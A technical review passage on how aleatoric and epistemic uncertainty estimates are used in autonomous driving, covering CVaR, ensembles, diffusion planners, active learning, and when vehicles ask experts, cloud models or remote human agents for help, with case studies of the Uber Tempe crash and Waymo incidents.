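Results from Bernhard and colleagues suggest that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not always matter. In a second version of their test, all the other drivers were aggressive and followed fixed rules, so outcomes were almost deterministic. They concluded that the spread of the learned returns then reflected only the network's errors. Choosing by CVaR still cut collisions from 2.10% to 1.18%. Caution about a wide spread of returns can therefore help even when the spread is epistemic, at least in familiar traffic.

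The closest thing to the missing comparison comes from bus scheduling. *RE-SAC* (2026) trained software to control a fleet of buses, using one part meant to guard against random conditions (aleatoric) and another meant to guard against gaps in the data (epistemic), then removed each part in turn. Over the last 100 training runs, the average reward was −458,000 with both parts, −519,000 with only the aleatoric part and −926,000 with only the epistemic part, which was also the least stable. Both parts helped, and the aleatoric one mattered more. But *RE-SAC* did not test a version that treats total uncertainty as one number, and it warns that the result does not establish a statistical split into the two kinds. The reward also measures how well the buses run, which is very different from avoiding a crash.

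Li and colleagues merge the two variances into one total, which their system uses to adjust how strictly a safety filter corrects the steering and acceleration. They object to limits that switch to a fixed backup, because these depend on the scenario and on hand-picked values. Recovery RL, one of their baselines, works this way. It got stuck in 42.0% of the runs and reached its destination in only 43.0%, while the two versions of their own system got stuck in about 3% and reached the destination in about 92%. These figures show that a fallback can make a vehicle useless if it takes over too easily, which also happened to the truck under the strictest limits. They do not show that merging is better, because the two designs differ in much more than their handling of uncertainty.

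*SEVI* (2026) uses the two signals separately on physical robots. A separate network estimates how risky a proposed action is and how uncertain that estimate is. If either value exceeds its limit, a recovery policy takes over until the proposed actions are acceptable again. This improves on the truck's design in two ways. The first limit applies to predicted risk rather than the variance of the return, so a harmless delay does not count as danger. *SEVI* also sets both limits using data held out from training, whereas the truck's collision rates come from the same 1,000 approaches on which Hoel and colleagues compared the limits.

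A promising approach would be to choose by CVaR in familiar traffic, which makes the truck slow down at a blind corner, and to keep the fallback for unfamiliar traffic. CVaR would then account for aleatoric uncertainty and the fallback for epistemic uncertainty. The crossing tests did not include this combination. Hoel and colleagues used α = 1, which reduces CVaR to the mean, in every run they report for Ensemble Quantile Networks.

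All the driving results in this section come from simulators, and Hoel and colleagues leave sensor noise to future work. Such noise could matter a great deal for the epistemic limit. If a camera system overestimates an ordinary car's speed by 8 m/s, the network receives the same input as it would from a speeding car, and the truck would refuse safe gaps. An underestimate would be worse, because a car actually travelling at 23 m/s would look familiar to the network and the epistemic uncertainty would stay within the limit.

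The studies also tested a narrow kind of novelty. At the crossings, only speed was unfamiliar. None of the studies tested the harder case of an unusual combination of ordinary values, or a new type of road user. Hoel does not claim in the thesis that the method makes a vehicle safe, and he assumes that a separate safety layer checks every decision. The uncertainty estimates could make that layer step in less often.

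## Using the estimates in motion planning

In the crossing tests, the truck's software picks one of three maneuvers. A motion planner has far more options because it must output a path with a speed at every point. It usually relies on one module to detect and classify the objects around the vehicle and another to predict where they will go, so their mistakes become part of its input. A learned planner can also propose a bad path even when the other modules have described the scene correctly.

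### What the object is

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB used the system's own data to reconstruct how it had classified her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
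| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the history that would have shown that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

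The recorded speeds show that the SUV could have stopped before the point of impact if it had braked when the software first chose "bicycle". It was then traveling at 20 m/s, about 50 m from that point, and could stop in about 42 m within its braking limits. When the software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained, which was too short for a stop within those limits. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

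The operator was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to her distraction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

Suppose the planner had received class probabilities, such as "40% vehicle, 30% bicycle, 30% unknown," instead of one changing label. A weighted mixture of the software's predictions would still have kept her out of the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, because the predictions for all three classes did. The class "pedestrian" never appears in the table. Even if it had, the software gave pedestrians no goal away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if the label stayed the same. A planner could have treated the rapid switching as a sign that neither the label nor the prediction based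 on it was reliable. The switching may have come from a gap in what the system had learned, which would make the uncertainty epistemic, but the timeline isn't enough to tell.

### Passing class probabilities on

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two path predictors with the same core design, HAICU and Trajectron++. Both output several possible behaviors for each road user, such as going straight or turning, each with a probability and a bell curve around every future position. Only HAICU takes the perception system's class probabilities as input.

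Both predictors fed the same planner, which uses stochastic model predictive control. At each time step it computes a path for the next few seconds that stays close to the route, moves smoothly and keeps clear of the predicted positions of other road users. The vehicle carries out only the first step, and then the planner computes a new path from new observations. The planner prepares a separate continuation for each set of behaviors, but all of them begin with the same first step, so that step has to be acceptable whether the other car goes straight or turns.

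The tests used nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded real traffic, in a closed-loop version where other vehicles react. A simple baseline assumed that every road user would keep its current velocity.

| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, planning 3 s ahead | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Overall score, planning 8 s ahead | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress, 8 s ahead | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
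| Time to collision, 8 s ahead | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |

With standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06 on the overall scores, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is clear at 8 seconds, but its lead over the constant-velocity baseline could be due to chance.

These results do not show that class probabilities help a planner, because nuPlan does not supply them and HAICU therefore ran without the input that sets it apart. Shah and colleagues had trained both predictors on another dataset that includes class probabilities, so HAICU may have learned something useful there, but other differences between the two trained networks could also explain the results.

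They attribute the better driving to better-calibrated predictions. On nuPlan, HAICU predicted positions less accurately than Trajectron++ at 8 seconds (an average error of 5.70 m against 4.71 m for the best of five samples), but its distributions gave the true paths a higher likelihood. However, the two predictors had the same calibration error at 8 seconds (0.13), and HAICU's was slightly worse at 3 seconds (0.19 against 0.17). The distributions differed more in size. Judging by their entropies, HAICU's uncertainty regions typically had about a sixth of the area at 8 seconds, which leaves the planner more room to drive.

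A second experiment partly supports this explanation. Shah and colleagues multiplied every predicted covariance, the matrix that sets the size and shape of the bell curve, by a factor between 1/4 and 5. HAICU's overall score was 0.73 without scaling, 0.77 at a factor of 1/3 and 0.64 at a factor of 5. Shrinking the regions let the vehicle make more progress but cut the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds at a factor of 1/4. But Trajectron++ never scored above 0.58, so the size of the regions can't explain the whole difference. Its regions may have been in the wrong places, as in one scene where it failed to predict another vehicle's right turn.

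Each predictor is a single network that learns its own variances, so the covariance mostly represents aleatoric uncertainty. Neither predictor estimates epistemic uncertainty, and either could output a small, confident region for a road user unlike any in its training data.

### Where another vehicle will go

Some predictors estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, start from a network that uses 3 seconds of observations of a car and its neighbors to predict the car's acceleration and rate of turning for the next 5 seconds. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts these into positions, so the predicted paths follow the model's physics.

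Five versions of the network were trained, each modified to output a variance for the acceleration and for the turn rate. Each version's predictions are sampled 16 times, and the motion model turns every sample into a path, which gives 80 paths per car. As in Kendall and Gal's decomposition, the average spread of the paths within a version is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the five versions' average paths is the epistemic uncertainty.

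The motion model is needed because small errors in acceleration grow into large errors in position. If a car consistently accelerates by 1 m/s² more than expected, it will be 0.5 m ahead of its predicted position after 1 second and 12.5 m ahead after 5. However, Chugh and Dorn draw a new acceleration for every time step, so the errors partly cancel. With independent errors of typically 1 m/s² every 0.2 seconds, the typical position error after 5 seconds would be only 2.9 m. Independent draws are unrealistic because a driver who starts braking usually keeps braking. Training partly compensates for this because the loss also compares the resulting positions with the true ones.

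On drone recordings of German highways, the five-network version reduced the average error after 5 seconds from 1.76 m to 1.49 m. A version with Monte Carlo dropout did no better than the original at 5 seconds (1.79 m).

Chugh and Dorn then corrected the size of the uncertainty regions with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how large a region must be. In 685 recorded scenes that the networks had not trained on, they measured how many predicted standard deviations separated the true position from the prediction at each time step. For each time step, they sorted the 685 distances and took the 652nd, the rank the method prescribes for 95% coverage. If that distance is 3, the new region for that time step extends 3 standard deviations in every direction.

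The share of true positions inside the regions rose from 62% to 95% for the ensemble and from 67% to 96% for dropout. The improvement may be smaller than it seems, because the ensemble's regions widened by only about a third and the paper describes the raw coverage as above the ideal at most confidence levels. Both would make sense if the lower figures are for an ellipse of one standard deviation, which should contain only 39% of positions.

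The 95% coverage is an average over all scenes, so coverage could be 97% in ordinary traffic and far lower in the few scenes where a driver does something rare. The guarantee also assumes that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes, so it would not apply to the car at 23 m/s.

This correction scales the total covariance by a single factor, so it does not use the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Chugh and Dorn did not test a planner.

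### From a region to a clearance

To use an uncertainty region, a planner has to turn it into a distance the vehicle must keep. Shah and colleagues do this by drawing an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's center with a chosen probability, and then enlarging it by the size of both vehicles. For a probability $p$, the ellipse extends $\sqrt{-2\ln(1-p)}$ standard deviations from the predicted center, which is 2.45 standard deviations at 95%.

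Suppose the truck, 12 m long and 2.5 m wide, is driving north, and a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is approaching from the east. The planner needs an estimate of where the truck may be in two seconds. The car's predicted position has a standard deviation of 2 m along its road and 0.5 m sideways.

- Along the car's road, the vehicles touch when their centers are 3.5 m apart or less (half the truck's width plus half the car's length). The ellipse adds 2.45 × 2 = 4.9 m, so the clearance is 8.4 m.
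- Along the truck's road, they touch at 6.9 m (half the truck's length plus half the car's width). The ellipse adds 1.2 m, so the clearance is 8.1 m.

The truck's center must stay outside a region with these two half-widths and rounded corners. A car at 15 m/s covers the additional 4.9 m in about a third of a second, so the uncertainty shortens the usable gap on each side of the car by that much time.

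Suppose that an ensemble's members disagree about the car's speed, which adds an epistemic variance of 12 m² to the aleatoric variance of 4 m². The total is 16 m², a standard deviation of 4 m, and the clearance along the car's road becomes 13.3 m. The clearance would be the same if the whole 16 m² were aleatoric. A planner that receives only the total keeps farther away in both cases. It cannot detect when the region itself may be unreliable and the truck should use a fallback instead.

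Shah and colleagues' region is larger than it needs to be, although they describe it as the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability. In the example, a truck that is level with the car and 8.4 m from its predicted center is hit only if the car is at least 4.9 m closer than predicted, which has a probability of about 0.7%, not 5%. A distance of 6.8 m would keep the probability below 5%.

The guarantee also covers only one vehicle at one moment. A 3-second plan with 0.3-second steps has ten such moments, so a 5% risk at each could add up to 50% in the worst case. The actual risk is much lower, because a car that is ahead of its prediction at one step is usually ahead at the next one too. Still, the 95% is not the chance that the whole path is safe.

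### Several models scoring one plan

A planner that learns by copying human or simulated drivers can also be uncertain about its own path. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, addressed this with an ensemble. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the 2017 vision paper, was one of the authors. Each member of the ensemble learns how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path in a given scene. The planner then searches for a path that scores well and ends near the goal. Their cautious version judges each path by its lowest score from any member:

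$$\text{plan} = \arg\max_{y}\ \min_{k}\ \log q_k(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the scene, $y$ is a path and $q_k$ is the probability density that member $k$ gives it. The term for the goal is left out here. Here are invented scores for two paths at the crossing:

| Path | Member A | Member B | Member C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | −1 | −1 | −8 | −3.3 | −8 |
| Creep forward | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

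A planner that used member A alone or the ensemble average would drive through. The cautious version creeps forward because, under member C, driving through is very unlike expert driving. The members' disagreement about driving through is also a warning sign, which Filos and colleagues measure as the variance of their scores. Like other measures of ensemble disagreement, this variance responds mostly to epistemic uncertainty.

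Filos and colleagues trained their planners in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on road types that town did not have. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the destination without a violation. The three ensemble versions differ only in how they combine the scores.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
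| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

A planner that uses the highest score accepts any path that one ensemble member rates highly, and it did no better overall than a single model. The gain therefore came from how the planner combined the scores, not just from having several networks. But the cautious version was not clearly better than averaging the scores. It did worse on hills, and its lead on the other two roads is within the margins of error. It also failed in more than half of the roundabout runs. Choosing cautiously among paths helps only if the ensemble gives a good path a reasonable score.

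To test whether the variance could warn of a crash, the researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the uncertainty 4 seconds before each crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but a single model's own score was not.

### Many samples from one model

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, which draws 128 candidate paths from one network. The network is a diffusion model trained on the paths of an expert driver in CARLA. It learns to turn random noise into similar paths, and different noise gives a different path. Each path has eight points covering the next 2 seconds. The network generates all 128 paths at once, so EnDfuser still runs at 29 frames per second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++, the system it extends.

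EnDfuser follows one of its 128 candidate paths, apparently picked at random. It also computes the speed each path implies and the variance of those speeds. A safety rule makes the vehicle brake if this variance exceeds 0.4 (a standard deviation of about 0.6 m/s).

The rule raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1 on the LAV benchmark, where the test towns are not in the training data. The paper calls this an increase of 1.7%, but it is 1.7 points, or 2.2%. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometer. The standard deviation of the score was 4 to 5 points over 27 evaluations, so the gain is small compared with the noise. On the Longest6 benchmark, which has denser traffic, the rule reduced collisions from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometer but lowered the score from 62.6 to 61.9, because more runs timed out.

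Wintel and colleagues tested whether the rule helped only by slowing the vehicle. They reduced LAV's speed everywhere and found that a large enough reduction gave a similar gain but caused more timeouts. They conclude that the rule brakes at more useful moments. They also report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on Longest6. That would be fewer than seven frames, which seems too few for the rule to have prevented several collisions. The intended figure may have been 0.1%, or about 700 frames.

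The word "ensemble" in the title refers to the 128 samples, which all come from the same weights, so their spread measures something different from the disagreement between separately trained networks. Suppose that in scenes like the current one, the expert stopped half the time and drove at 8 m/s the other half. A well-trained diffusion model would reproduce this split, with about 64 samples stopping and 64 driving on. The speed variance would be about 16 m²/s², all of it aleatoric.

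Two separately trained models could also produce the same total variance of 16 if every sample from one stopped and every sample from the other drove at 8 m/s. That variance would be epistemic, but the first model alone would produce 128 identical samples with a variance of zero. A single model's spread can grow in an unfamiliar scene, but its training does not require this, so a narrow spread is not evidence that the scene is familiar.

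Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. When they inspected the 100 most uncertain moments of one evaluation, 83 involved interactions with other road users, and they interpret the uncertainty in these as at least partly aleatoric. They found no clear cause for the other 17. They also traced some of the sideways spread in the paths to flawed training data. The system receives only the next point on its route, about 30 m from the last one, so when a path extends beyond that point, the network has no route information about which way to turn.

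### Planners with only aleatoric estimates

Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, apply Kendall and Gal's noise on the class scores to a map of the road as seen from above, which the network builds from camera images. For each pixel of the map, the software averages the class probabilities over several noisy draws and adds up the classes that a vehicle can drive on. If the resulting probability is $p$ and its entropy in bits is $H$, the pixel's score is

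$$S = p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H.$$

A pixel with $p$ = 0.99 scores 0.95, one with $p$ = 0.9 scores 0.71, and one with $p$ = 0.5 scores 0.5. The planner, a diffusion model, generates several paths. Each path's rating depends on its lowest-scoring pixel, and the software rejects paths that cross areas it classifies as non-drivable.

Including the entropy doesn't change how the map ranks the paths. The entropy depends only on $p$, and $S$ always rises with $p$, so the path with the highest minimum score is also the path with the highest minimum probability. The entropy does change how much weight the map gets relative to the planner's own preferences. The noise matters more because it pulls $p$ toward the middle of its range. In the earlier example of noisy class scores, the noise lowered a probability from 0.88 to 0.71, which here would lower the pixel's score from 0.68 to 0.53.

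Ryu and colleagues tested the system on hard and safety-critical scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark of real recordings in which other vehicles don't react to the system. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and several other measures.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera network and planner only | 59.70 |
| With the road map, no uncertainty | 66.55 |
| With the road map and uncertainty | 69.19 |
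| With the road map, uncertainty and a lane-keeping term | 69.74 |

The map alone added almost 7 points, and the uncertainty added 2.6 more. A system that used laser scans as well as cameras scored 66.24. But attaching the uncertainty to the outlines of the road instead of to each pixel gave a score of 59.02, slightly below that of the version without a map.

At the blind crossing, such a map would probably handle the hidden stretch of road well. The cameras can't see behind the building, and the network has learned that such areas are hard to label, so paths through them score lower. But the map could miss an object that the network has never learned to recognize. A trailer lying on its side might look like pale road surface, and a network with one set of weights could label it "drivable" with little noise. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty about the model to future work. The map also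 doesn't predict who will be on the road. The road ahead of a car at 23 m/s is empty when the cameras record it, so the map would give the truck no reason to avoid it.

*Mimir* (Xing, Zheng et al., 2025) attaches a learned spread to the point that the vehicle should reach in 4 seconds. One part of the system picks this goal point, and another plans a path toward it. An exact goal point can mislead the planner if it is wrong, for instance if it is off the road at a fork. Mimir therefore outputs a spread for the point's two coordinates and converts it into a weight that controls how strongly the features at that point influence the path.

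On a test set of mostly synthetic scenes, a planner without a goal point scored 28.9, and adding the goal point raised this to 31.1. These scores can't be compared with those in the previous table. Modeling the goal point's uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution gave no further gain, which Xing and colleagues attribute to the Gaussian's sensitivity to outliers, which made training unstable. A Laplace distribution raised the score to 33.3. The module that estimates the spread also corrects the goal point's position, so some of this 2.2-point gain may come from a better goal rather than from modeling its uncertainty. Xing and colleagues considered ensembles like the one Filos and colleagues used, but rejected them because training several models makes deployment more expensive.

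### Whether the split improved the driving

None of these studies shows that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty improves driving more than using the total. The planners in *SUPER-AD* and *Mimir* use only a learned aleatoric part, EnDfuser uses a spread of unknown origin, and Filos and colleagues use only the disagreement between models. Chugh and Dorn compute both parts but add them together before using them.

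A direct test of whether separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps would compare at least three versions of one planner: one that ignores uncertainty, one that uses the total, and one that responds differently to each part. If the planner's only response is to increase its clearance, the separation can't help, because clearance depends on the total. The third version would need another response, such as a fallback when epistemic uncertainty is large.

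If the two estimates rise and fall together across the test scenes, as they often do, their total is just as informative. The test would therefore need both blocked views in ordinary traffic and clear views of unfamiliar traffic, like the truck's two situations at the crossing.

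## Using epistemic uncertainty to choose training data and ask for help

A fallback maneuver gets the truck through one approach but doesn't fill the gap in the network's training, so the truck will fall back again the next time it meets a car at 23 m/s. Epistemic uncertainty can also help fill that gap, because it shows what the software could still learn from more data or from a person with more knowledge.

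### Adding situations to the simulator

Hoel and colleagues propose two uses for epistemic uncertainty but tested neither. Engineers could steer training toward the states where the current software needs more training. Once a truck trained in a simulator drives on real roads, it could also detect situations with high epistemic uncertainty and add them to the simulator automatically.

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty matters more for choosing training data than for choosing a maneuver. In an invented example, "go" has an aleatoric variance of 12 and an epistemic variance of 0.5 at the blind corner, and 2 and 8 with a speeding car in full view. A team that ranks situations by total variance will simulate more blind corners (12.5 against 10). After a million more of them, the variance at the corner is still about 12, so it still ranks first. Ranking by epistemic variance puts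 the speeding car first, and it drops off the list once the networks have trained on it.

The ranking misses situations that all ten networks get wrong in the same way, so a team should also add crashes and some randomly chosen approaches to the training data.

Adding these examples can also make the network overestimate the danger behind the building. If a third of the simulated cars now speed and hardly any real ones do, a hidden car is more likely to be speeding in the simulator than on the road. The team can correct for this by giving the added examples less weight in training.

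### How much one label would teach

For categories, a standard score for choosing examples is the expected information gain, also known as BALD. It is the disagreement formula again, which also equals the amount by which one label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)] = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_z[H(\theta \mid z)],$$

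where $z$ is the unknown label.

Suppose two models are equally plausible. For a car that signals while speeding up, one gives a 90% chance of a turn and the other 10%. The averaged forecast is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each model's own forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53 bits. The right-hand side gives the same number. Uncertainty about which model is right starts at 1 bit. If the car turns, Bayes' rule raises the first model's probability to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits, and if it goes straight, the second model's probability rises to 90% with the same result.

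An ordinary car for which both models give 50% would rank just as high by entropy, but its score is zero because neither outcome would be evidence for one model over the other.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that when data are scarce, this score, like the aleatoric formula, is a poor estimate of what unlimited data would do. For the learner that starts with every turning rate equally plausible, the score is 0.28 bits, whatever the true rate is. If half the cars turn, the forecast will still be 50% after unlimited data, so the true long-run reduction in uncertainty is zero. If every car turns, the forecast becomes certain and the reduction is the full 1 bit.

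Watching a single car does reduce the learner's uncertainty about the turning rate by exactly 0.28 bits, whether or not the car turns.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple models where they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly. With few observations, the score estimated the next observation's effect on the parameters better than it estimated the long-run change in the forecast. Both estimates had errors because the learner simulated future data poorly, and the errors shrank as observations accumulated.

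This would explain a result from active-learning experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, in which the learner chooses its own training examples. Choosing examples by information gain gave more accurate models, even though plain entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. A learner that adds a few examples at a time and then updates needs to know what the next few will teach it. The researchers do not claim that this result holds everywhere.

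They also point out that learning about parameters doesn't always improve the predictions that matter. Labels for odd vehicles in a quarry might teach the network a lot that is irrelevant at a junction. A related score measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty in the model's predictions on the inputs it will face, and it can work even better. For the truck, that means weighting situations by how likely they are on its routes and how serious a mistake there would be.

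### Asking an expert during training

More practice in a difficult situation leads to more crashes before the software finds a good response, at least in a simulator. Abouelazm and colleagues let the learner get help from an expert instead. The expert is the rule-based program that drives the other cars in the CARLA simulator, and is available only during training.

The learner asks when either kind of uncertainty is high. Here are three of its output heads, with invented returns for "go":

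| | Worst quarter | Second | Third | Best quarter | CVaR, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Head B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Head C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first epistemic measure is the average distance between the heads' return distributions. A and B differ by 14, 4, 4 and 4, or 6.5 on average. A and C differ by 4.5 on average, and B and C by 4, so the mean of the three distances is 5. The second measure is the variance of the heads' CVaRs, here 13.6. Only the first measure reflects differences between the heads' predictions of good outcomes. If one head predicts 2, 2, 8, 8 and another 2, 2, 3, 3, the distance is 2.5, but both CVaRs are 2, so the second measure is zero.

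The aleatoric measure is the variance of the heads' averages at the low quantiles. In the table these averages are 0.67 and 6.67, so their variance is 9.

Nobody knows in advance what counts as a high value, and the values fall during training, so Abouelazm and colleagues keep a list of recent values for each measure. The learner asks for advice when a new value exceeds a set percentile of either list. With a 90th percentile limit, about one in ten new values would still exceed it once the values had settled, however good the learner had become, so a budget caps the share of training in which the learner can get advice.

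The timing of the advice turned out to matter a great deal. In the best version, the learner follows the expert for five steps and then has to manage alone for at least five. This table gives the percentage of successful test runs at junctions that were not used in training, with the second epistemic measure:

| Training | Traffic at 75% of capacity | Traffic at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0 | 55.3 |
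| Advice for one step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3 | 52.7 |
| Advice for five steps, 25% budget | 69.4 | 57.7 |
| Advice for five steps, 50% budget | 73.5 | 60.7 |
| Advice for five steps, 75% budget | 64.2 | 47.1 |

The gain of 5 to 7 points is about as large as the standard deviations, which are mostly between 3 and 7 points, and it comes from only three training runs per version. One-step advice did no better than no advice, perhaps because one step of braking teaches little about how to yield. With too much advice, the learner did worse than with none.

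Abouelazm and colleagues did not compare their method with giving advice at random moments or requesting it based on only one kind of uncertainty. The results therefore show that a moderate amount of sustained advice helped, but not that uncertainty was the right signal for requesting it or that the two kinds of uncertainty needed to be separated.

Asking for help because of aleatoric uncertainty can be useful, since an expert can demonstrate a slower, safer approach even though it can't teach the learner where hidden cars are. But this expert has access to the state of every vehicle in the simulator. At the truck's blind corner, it would drive through when the side road was empty and stop when it wasn't, and the learner would not see why.

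Suppose one approach in ten has a hidden car. The learner drives through 100 times and crashes 10 times. The expert, who can see the hidden cars, meets the same 100 approaches, drives through the 90 safe ones and stops for the other 10. In the combined records, "go" ends in a crash 10 times out of 190, or about 5%, which is about half the true risk. An expert limited to what the learner can see would not cause this error.

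### Asking only if the answer would change the maneuver

Asking for advice has little downside during training, but on the road a vehicle has to wait for an answer, so it should ask only if the answer could change what it does.

Suppose a self-driving car is unsure whether a parked vehicle ahead is a van or a pickup, with each equally likely, and whether a pedestrian at the curb will step out, which has a 10% chance. The car will pass the parked vehicle at the same distance and lose 2 seconds either way. Yielding to the pedestrian would lose 6 seconds. Keeping its speed would lose no time if she waits, but if she steps out, we count the harm as equivalent to a 500-second delay, a figure that is far too low. The expected loss from keeping its speed is therefore 50 seconds, compared with 6 for yielding, so the car yields.

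| | Entropy | Expected cost now | Expected cost with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of parked vehicle | 1.00 bit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pedestrian's intention | 0.47 bits | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

With a perfect answer, the car could keep its speed nine times out of ten and yield once, for an average of 0.6. A system that asks about whatever is most uncertain would ask about the parked vehicle, but the pedestrian's intention is the one worth asking about, even though it is also aleatoric. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is therefore useful for choosing training data but a poor guide to which questions the car should ask.

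The value of asking for help depends on how accurate the answer is. If a helper judges pedestrians correctly 90% of the time and replies "she will wait", the chance that she steps out is still 1.2%. The average loss from keeping speed is then 6.1, slightly more than from yielding. The car should yield whatever the helper replies, so the answer has no value.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, apply this idea to a car that can consult a large vision-language model in the cloud. The onboard planner first computes the cost $J$ of its best path in a cautious version of the scene, with the obstacles enlarged to allow for errors in their position. It then samples possible scenes $\xi$, plans a path in each, and averages the relative savings:

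$$\text{expected planning gain} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{J_{\text{cautious}} - J(\xi)}{J_{\text{cautious}}}\right].$$

If the cautious path has a cost of 10 and four sampled scenes give costs of 10, 10, 4 and 4, the gain is 0.3. The car sends a request if the gain, minus penalties for computing and delay, exceeds a threshold and the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The reply only suggests a path, and the onboard planner keeps control.

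On a simulated 110 m route with four objects of unfamiliar types, the car sent two requests and finished in 22.4 seconds, while a car that asked every 5 seconds sent four and finished in 24.1 seconds. At a crossroads, the car used a reply to overtake a slow vehicle that the other car stayed behind, and finished 26.2% sooner. With one unfamiliar object on the route, asking at fixed intervals was slightly faster (44.0 seconds against 44.9).

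These baselines omit the obvious comparison, a car that asks for help whenever its perception is uncertain, so the experiments do not directly test the claim in the title. Chen and colleagues vary only the positions of obstacles and leave other road users' intentions to future work, so their system could not yet handle the pedestrian.

The formula also has a weakness, because it counts an answer as valuable only if it lowers the path cost. If one sampled scene is worse than the cautious one and has a path cost of 15, it contributes −0.5, although a warning about that scene might be the most useful answer. Enlarging the obstacles should make such scenes rare, but it does not protect against an object that the car has not detected.

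### Asking a person

Driverless taxis already on the road usually get help from a person. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They oversee some 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 each, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often their agents step in. The median one-way network delay is 150 milliseconds to Waymo's US centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, so most of the wait for help must come from agents reading the scene or from requests queued ahead.

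The people a vehicle asks for help can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked its remote agents, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

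All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026), which ran the inquiry, argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. A vehicle could treat the agent's reply as evidence to combine with its own estimate. If it estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active, and agents are right 95% of the time, the chance after a "No" is still 11%, which is a good reason to stay put and ask again.

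### Many vehicles asking at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation first. The company introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution. Neither of its accounts of the outage mentions aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

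The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of them spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some vehicles waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

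Waymo's vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in that area. Waymo cautions that not all were at dark lights and that some were due to ordinary traffic. The vehicle eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

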